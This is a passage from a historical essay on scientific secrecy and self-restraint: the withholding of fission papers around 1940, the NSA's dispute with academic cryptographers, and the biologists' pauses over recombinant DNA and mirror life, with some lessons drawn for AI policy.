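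They left the decision to the head of the physics department, George Pegram. While he considered it, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, joined the plan. So did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

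Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a letter that other Americans had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart explains more fully that the French had read a press release about neutrons that a group in Washington had detected, and believed the secret was already out. But those were delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

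But the French had other reasons too. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The pact was unprecedented and seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, so his group doubted that everyone would keep to it. They feared losing funding for nuclear power research if somebody else published first, and they expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway. They also thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium that a practical bomb would need.

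Both Fermi and the French assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure fission neutrons. Weart found only two groups making these measurements, in Paris and at Columbia. An agreement between those two might have kept their results out of print for some months, but the belief that everyone else was about to publish helped defeat the plan. Pegram was also misinformed when he decided to publish. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

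On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart credits this paper with prompting physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, though they might soon have done so anyway. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery during 1939, reports that it was "common knowledge" that an immensely destructive bomb had become a closer prospect.

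### Journals begin to hold papers back

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was neutral, mostly kept publishing.

Szilard started by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with his calculations of how uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, could sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor not to print it. He also let the White House know, through Albert Einstein, that he would publish the paper unless the government acted. The government's uranium committee met again in April, but an admiral who attended merely suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

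That spring Fermi finished measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon was by far the easiest candidate to obtain. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Weart calls the paper the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay it.

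On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made element 93, later called neptunium. Making it was the first step in Turner's process, although they had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped settle the argument over secrecy. But Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a committee to control publication, in April according to the Smyth Report and around the beginning of June according to Weart.

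Breit wrote to the editors of American journals and asked them to send him any fission paper they were unsure about printing. He circulated each one to his subcommittee, which included Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and told the editor whether to print it. Withheld papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure, but France was now collapsing. Within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was complete, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

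### Germany and the graphite measurement

Weart thinks the physicists might conceivably have changed the course of the war by withholding the carbon value. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that carbon would not work in a reactor using natural uranium. German researchers turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. If they had read Fermi's much lower value, they might have doubted Bothe's.

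Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the idea that a mistaken measurement misled Germany. A German calculation had put the most neutron absorption that a carbon reactor could tolerate at 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite and estimated 7.5 for pure carbon, give or take 1. These figures were too high, mainly because he relied on a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which the Americans also used. But even after correction, the figure for his graphite is 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the purified graphite used to complete Fermi's first reactor in December 1942. Much of the difference comes from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe's sample contained more of it than any graphite the Americans considered.

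Wilhelm Hanle, a colleague of Bothe's, detected the boron within months. In its February 1942 review, the German army also acknowledged the boron, but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce in quantity. The American solution depended on unusually clean petroleum coke from one Pennsylvania oil company, and on the power to commandeer a graphite manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and needed the coke it had to make steel.

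Park and colleagues write about graphite rather than secrecy, but their findings make it much less likely that withholding Fermi's number mattered. His 1940 value for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, which they think he reached through errors in his experiment. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, had predicted exactly the same value in 1939. If Fermi had published his result, the Germans would have had a reason to suspect impurities several months earlier. They might then have looked harder for clean coke while the army was still interested, though they would still have had to find it.

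The historian Mark Walker also gives graphite a small role in explaining why Germany had no Manhattan Project. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, he argues that Nazi officials and German scientists believed nobody could develop nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. Secrecy may have helped preserve that belief, since optimistic American papers could have shaken it, but this is harder to test than a claim about one measurement.

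### What the Soviet Union inferred from the silence

Soviet physicists had learned much from open publication. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) drew on recent research papers, most of them from abroad, to urge military work on atomic energy. Then Germany invaded, most Soviet physicists went into war work, and nuclear research stopped.

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron, wanted to restart Soviet nuclear research. He failed to persuade his colleagues or the officials he approached. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to the New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. The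 censorship had created the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom describes, because an expert could tell from the gap in the journals which subject mattered. The censorship was itself public, since TIME reported during the war that American science had adopted voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

Flerov's letter might not have made a difference by itself, because Soviet spies were already reporting much more than he could infer. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that soon after the German invasion of June 1941, intelligence sources revealed that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted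 by both scientists and intelligence reports. By mid-1943 Kurchatov was praising more than 200 intelligence documents on producing plutonium and enriched uranium.

How much the spies contributed compared with Soviet scientists is still contentious. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute about it in Russia during the 1990s. One of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in 1950 to passing on a great deal about American nuclear weapons. Censoring journals could not stop someone inside the project from passing on secrets, so the Soviet Union would have been well informed even if physicists had withheld every paper on fission.

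### Britain works in parallel

The work of British physicists, who were never the target of the secrecy, shows how far a capable group could get without the withheld American papers. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, concluded that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. In December John Cockcroft suggested in a letter that plutonium deserved investigation, while Turner's paper on the subject remained unpublished. The British decided to concentrate their limited manpower on uranium.

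By summer 1941 the British were confident that a uranium bomb would work. The Smyth Report points out that an American review committee had not seen the British findings, so the two countries assessed the prospects independently, a small instance of multiple discovery. But the officials in charge of American war research had seen British drafts, and British optimism helped persuade them to expand the American programme. The allies were exchanging results privately and publishing nothing, which was close to what Szilard had wanted in 1935.

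### From voluntary silence to the law

The government released the Smyth Report within days of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It outlined the whole project and discussed plutonium in some detail. As Shapin argues in a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the bombing had already given away the biggest secret, that such a weapon was possible.

The Smyth Report also became a standard for deciding what else scientists could publish. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters between Tate and two other physicists about the withheld papers. In March 1946 Tate sent 18 of the papers to the printer because he judged that the Smyth Report had already indicated everything in them. Many appeared in April, including two on the discovery of plutonium that had been withheld since early 1941. Richard Tolman, who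 had led the committee on declassifying the project's work, advised Tate that he had no legal obligation to consult anyone, but that it would be prudent.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 soon narrowed that freedom by creating a special legal category for nuclear secrets, "restricted data". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government can even classify nuclear weapons information that private citizens produce without its involvement, and last did so in 2001. Wellerstein, quoted in World BEYOND War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*, writes that scientists' own censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication".

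Laws against disclosing nuclear secrets could not stop people from working them out independently. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had already started from the Smyth Report and worked out much more for themselves, according to Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012). Decades later Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, uncovered the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how the government tried to suppress his drawings and eventually dropped the case. Szilard himself had changed his mind about what secrecy could achieve. CERN Courier lists him among the scientists who told policymakers that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret, and that they had to control the fissionable material.

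### The five questions

The physicists held back only the publication of their research. At the same time, they were pressing the government to fund more of it, and most of them later helped build the bomb.

Physicists had more to gain by withholding a result if few others could reach it on their own. By Weart's count, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all realised by February 1940 that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator, so withholding that idea denied a rival very little. He credits only the Americans with discovering that carbon was suitable, so there was more to gain by withholding that discovery.

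Nobody could enforce the restraint in 1939, and one unwilling laboratory was enough to end the plan. Breit's later system needed only the editors' cooperation, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. It was still voluntary, and it probably depended on the war. Breit met some scepticism even in June 1940, and most of the physicists whose papers he might have had to judge soon joined secret projects anyway.

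The first attempt to withhold papers lasted about three weeks. Under the second, some papers went unpublished for more than five years. But Soviet intelligence learned of British and American atomic bomb research little more than a year after Breit's committee began its work.

**How did people use the time, and what harm did the delay do?** They used the time to build the weapon before Germany could, though Germany turned out not to be close. They did not use it to develop a defence. Szilard thought that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay, because they had no reputation to fall back on. By 1946 Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, believed that further delay would do "actual harm" to research. The discoverers of plutonium still received credit for their work, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the Nobel Prize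 in Chemistry in 1951.

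## The dispute over publishing cryptography, 1976 to 2000

Most of the physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 wanted to help their government. In the 1970s, academics and the government took opposite sides in a dispute over cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and designs American ones, had kept nearly all advanced cryptography in the United States to itself. Then university researchers began publishing methods that the agency regarded as secret.

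### Encryption with a public key

With older ciphers, two people who want to exchange secret messages must first agree on a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this step, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the owner has the private key that decrypts it.

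The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version known as RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product.

In a toy example, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of the private key, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The receiver found the private key by looking for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to do the same. Anyone can factor 33, but the primes had about 50 digits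 each when Landau described the system in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* in 1988.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the government's worries about publication. Other countries might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or realise that their existing ones were weak and replace them. They might also learn something that helped them break American codes. The United States could not change its codes quickly, because it kept encryption equipment for decades. Some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

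Shevlane and Dafoe's framework applies unusually here. A strong cipher is a defence, and publishing it helps anyone with messages to protect. The NSA objected because it was often the attacker. Hellman replied that businesses and private citizens also needed protection, since they were putting more information on computers. He thought weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security.

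### A letter, a secrecy order and a draft law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work without government approval could violate arms export rules, which covered encryption equipment and technical data about it. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

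Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the lawyer added that Stanford could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students stood on stage while he presented their papers, because the university could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills than a student's. The government took no action. By then Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the inventors of RSA, had offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

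Meyer's legal theory soon lost much of its force. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes a Justice Department memorandum of May 1978, which concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. But the memorandum was not binding, and the rules stayed in effect.

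The government had a firmer legal basis for secrecy orders on patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at its Milwaukee campus. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to tell nobody about its principles except federal agents, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date. The university protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Bremer (1978) explained that summer, in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, that the foundation had never used the formal appeal procedure. He credited the withdrawal to the university administration's contacts, which an inventor without a university might not have had.

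Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA at about the time Meyer sent his letter. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, one faction told him to do nothing, arguing that any public discussion would prompt other countries to buy better equipment. Inman first sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a federal board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms of five years for violations. Neither Congress nor the White House wanted the bill.

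The NSA could also try to influence research before it began. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work, agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals in cryptography, but said it would not accept an objection without reasons. The NSA reviewed the proposal that led to RSA, but the wording was so general that nobody at the agency noticed the threat, which shows how hard it is to stop a discovery by vetting research plans. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund Adleman's next project. He feared that his results would be classified, and the foundation eventually paid for the work instead. In its award letter, the foundation told him that if a result might need to be classified, he should hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

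### Voluntary review before publication

Inman then turned to persuasion. At Berkeley, he and a hostile group of professors spent an hour talking past each other, until a university official asked the professors what they would do if he were telling the truth about the danger. They began to discuss compromises. In early 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He asked academics for a dialogue, but warned that the government might sometimes have to impose restrictions.

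The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge for themselves how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary procedure:

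- The NSA would invite authors to send it a manuscript when they sent it to a journal.
- The agency would return it promptly with any suggested changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

Hellman voted for the proposal. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that could be used against real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. He also thought that spying on private companies endangered the country more than open research did.

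By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by Wallerstein's count, or 35 by Landau's. Both say it raised security concerns about two. Authors had submitted more than 500 papers by early 1988, and the NSA said it had requested changes in only a small number. At least one researcher chose not to publish after the agency asked. The later figures don't support Pierce's 1984 claim, taken from a 1982 book about the agency, that the system had failed because researchers were ignoring it.

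The low rate of objections may mean that few papers were dangerous, or that the NSA saw only the harmless ones, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit theirs. The agency worried that it would miss a major breakthrough, and it disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals already had.

Accounts differ on whether the review ended. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect. Both could be right if it formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it. Banks and software companies needed encryption by then, and a review designed for a small group of academics had no power over them.

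### How long two secrets lasted

Government cryptographers had made some of the academics' discoveries first, which makes it possible to measure how long secrecy delayed everyone else. At GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, James Ellis described the idea of public-key encryption in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a method essentially the same as RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not acknowledge their work publicly until 1997.

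The other secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker takes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM's cryptographers knew the method by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard for unclassified data. They and the NSA kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990.

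| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method using prime factors | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | at least 16 years |

The NSA's history puts the gap for RSA at five years, close to the figure in the table.

The difference probably has much to do with how many outsiders were working on the problem. Anyone who thought about connecting thousands of computers could see that exchanging keys by courier would be difficult. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working on it independently of Diffie and Hellman. After Diffie and Hellman described what a public-key system should do, the MIT group needed only about a year to build one, using centuries-old number theory.

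Few outsiders were looking for differential cryptanalysis. Academics had hardly any modern ciphers to practise on until the government published the DES design in the mid-1970s, so they had only about 15 years to find the attack. IBM had also designed DES, the cipher they studied most, to resist it. The designers did not publish the reasons for their design because doing so would have revealed the attack.

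This secrecy also misled critics of DES. The NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten the cipher's key. IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit cipher has 256 times as many keys to try as a 56-bit one. According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's other changes seem to have made the cipher stronger against differential cryptanalysis, but critics reasonably suspected that the agency had weakened the rest of the cipher too, perhaps by adding a trapdoor. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it, but the declassified account of the key length makes his denial hard to believe.

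Two discoveries are too few to give a general rate. The gaps also measure only the time until someone published, and a foreign intelligence agency could have found either method earlier and kept it secret.

### The government gives up control of ideas, then of code

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, considered whether open science was giving the Soviet Union an advantage. It concluded that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm the country's security. The panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only if a technology was moving quickly from science to application, had direct military uses, and would soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, or share the technology only with friendly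 countries that had equally good controls, so that the Soviet Union couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

President Reagan adopted a similar approach in September 1985. His directive NSDD-189 states that the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It also states that the government should classify federally funded university research if national security requires control over it. Officials could still keep research secret, but they were supposed to decide this openly under the classification rules instead of sending vague warnings about exports.

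The directive left encryption products under export control. In 1996 software with keys longer than 40 bits generally still needed an arms-export licence. DES, already two decades old, had about 65,000 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher. The controls also reduced the use of strong encryption inside the United States, because many companies did not want to make separate domestic and export versions. Foreign companies sold their own encryption products.

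Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew this decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

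They never ruled on it, because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and anyone could put openly available source code on the internet after notifying the government. In April 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government, but so did software companies that were losing sales abroad, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

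### The five questions

The restraints applied mainly to publication and later to exports. The research continued with funding from the National Science Foundation and eventually from the NSA, which started its own programme of unclassified grants. Hellman was one of the first to apply.

Few people could have done the work in the early years. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and most of them knew one another. But some of the best were outside the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two other Israelis had invented for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had done the work in Israel with Israeli money and already lectured on it in at least three countries. The government withdrew the order within two days of researchers and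 a reporter calling the NSA, and the agency seems to have helped the inventors.

Officials could block a patent or refuse an export licence, but they had no accepted power to stop an academic from publishing unclassified work. Inman never got a law for cryptography like the one on nuclear secrets.

The secrecy order imposed on Davida lasted about two months, the voluntary review lasted at least a decade, and the export controls on strong encryption lasted until 2000.

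The NSA gained less from the delay than it had expected, because encryption spread slowly anyway. Inman later said that there had been little demand for it outside governments, so foreign traffic stayed readable for longer than the agency had predicted. Even people who used good ciphers often chose bad keys. The delay also left everyone else with weaker protection. After thieves stole part of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, Inman said that if he could decide again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could get encryption into use. Hellman had been right about the need for encryption, but he later said he regretted following his ego during the dispute and not trying to understand both sides.

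### What carries over to AI

AI is also mathematics and software, so governments would face some of the same difficulties in restricting it. Researchers can explain a method in a lecture and copy a program at almost no cost. A funder may fail to recognise a dangerous proposal, as the NSA did with RSA. The two secrecy gaps also suggest that a laboratory can keep an unexpected technique secret longer than a solution to a problem that all its rivals are working on.

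The comparison with AI is weakest on hardware. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run RSA after reading about it. Someone who reads how to train a frontier model still needs a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies can make or afford. Governments can count and restrict chips much as they do uranium, so they may be able to slow the building of frontier models without censoring papers. Chip controls become less effective once a developer releases a model's weights.

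Voluntary review would also be harder to copy in AI. The NSA could judge cryptography papers because its own staff did similar research, often years ahead of the academics. Wallerstein doubted that other fields had an equivalent. The companies that build frontier AI models often know more about them than the officials who would review them. AI also has far more than a few dozen researchers.

The legal protections that cryptographers won may not cover much of this work either. NSDD-189 applies to research that scientists would ordinarily publish, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Bernstein's argument relied on programmers reading source code to learn one another's ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so a court could protect a paper describing a model and still let the government restrict copies of the model.

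## Biologists pause their own work on recombinant DNA and mirror life

In the cryptography dispute, the government wanted restraint and most researchers resisted. In the same decade, molecular biologists asked one another to stop some of their own recombinant DNA experiments, and nearly all of them did so until they had safety rules. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their field never to build mirror life, although several of them had hoped to build it themselves.

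### Berg postpones an experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. Biologists cut and join the pieces with enzymes and put the result into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. They can then get enough copies of a single gene to study it, or use the bacteria to make a human protein such as insulin.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He meant to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, one of his students, described the plan that summer on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry the tumour virus's genes into people. Berg at first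 thought the worry was exaggerated, but after talking to colleagues he could not be sure that the risk was zero. His group joined the DNA in a test tube and published the result in 1972, but he postponed putting it into bacteria.

Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, and other biologists soon wanted to use it. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy asked Berg to form a committee.

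### The letter of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

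They asked scientists to be cautious with animal DNA in general, but not to stop working with it. The moratorium would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the following year. Nobody could enforce any of this, but as far as anyone could tell, laboratories complied.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They disagreed for days. Some thought the danger was imaginary, and Watson now wanted to end the moratorium he had helped to start. In one session, lawyers explained who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which seems to have focused the participants' attention.

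The participants replaced the halt with containment requirements that grew stricter with an experiment's estimated risk. Some containment was physical, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, and some was biological. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few experiments, including some with genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should not be done yet.

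The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter in places than the Asilomar agreement. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and were binding on anyone who received NIH funding.

Later evidence mostly supported the optimists. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then led a direct test under the strictest containment. Their group put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice hardly ever became infected, although the virus itself infects mice easily. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory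 care. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria.

### Why the halt held, and what Asilomar left out

The 1974 halt covered a narrow set of experiments and left biologists plenty of other work. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and most of their leaders knew one another. The laboratories had no products to sell yet, and they depended on public funders, who could make the halt a condition of their grants. The scientists also knew when they would meet to reconsider. A group that held back therefore risked losing only a few months, and could expect its rivals to lose the same. Virologists similarly paused some experiments on bird flu in 2012.

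Compliance became harder once researchers were competing for a valuable discovery. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to isolate the insulin gene used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The halt also applied only to people who chose to join it. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later said there had been little time and that safety was the urgent problem. Critics reply that the biologists had reduced a political question to a question about laboratory accidents that only they were qualified to answer. Hardly any outsiders attended apart from some journalists and a few lawyers.

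In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

Watson later considered the moratorium a mistake because the danger turned out to be so small. But nobody knew that in 1974, and some of the evidence came from experiments scientists did under the containment rules.

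### A bacterium made of mirror-image molecules

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each. Its DNA is built from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. No such organism exists, and existing life can't evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and this change would have to happen all at once. A laboratory might eventually build one.

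In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to recognise reversed ones. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium could then spread like an invasive species, and Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

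Medicine would not help much. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that few existing antibiotics would work, because most also depend on handedness. Companies might develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

Much of the case against mirror life is extrapolation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by scientists who want safeguards, concedes that nobody can confirm some of the risks without creating the organism. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, as well as hiding it from the immune system. Adamala and colleagues think it might not need a special way to infect people. Ordinary bacteria constantly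 get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and people stay healthy because their immune systems clear them. If they are right, the reversal would remove the main defence, but without creating the organism, scientists can test the argument only in part, through experiments with mirror molecules.

### The warning of December 2024

The warning had 38 authors in nine countries, including China, India and the United States. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, say that their co-authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. The Express Tribune reported in *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists are more persuasive when they give up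 their own technology than when they warn about someone else's.

They estimated that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The Think Global Health article gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, expects mirror organisms sooner, in about five years. But Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that such organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

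Recent progress somewhat supports the shorter estimates. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled SpudCell from non-living chemicals, according to The Straits Times. It can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell has ordinary handedness and isn't fully alive, but scientists are learning to combine parts into increasingly lifelike systems. The same article cites a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that an AI model more capable than any then in existence could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium.

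Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They rejected the solution that biologists had adopted at Asilomar. A mirror bacterium could be made to depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as Brenner had wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. But it might evolve out of that dependence, or somebody could deliberately remove the safeguard. Biologists at Asilomar thought a small leak of weakened bacteria would be tolerable, but Adamala and colleagues think a single escape of mirror bacteria could be irreversible.

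### What funders and governments have decided

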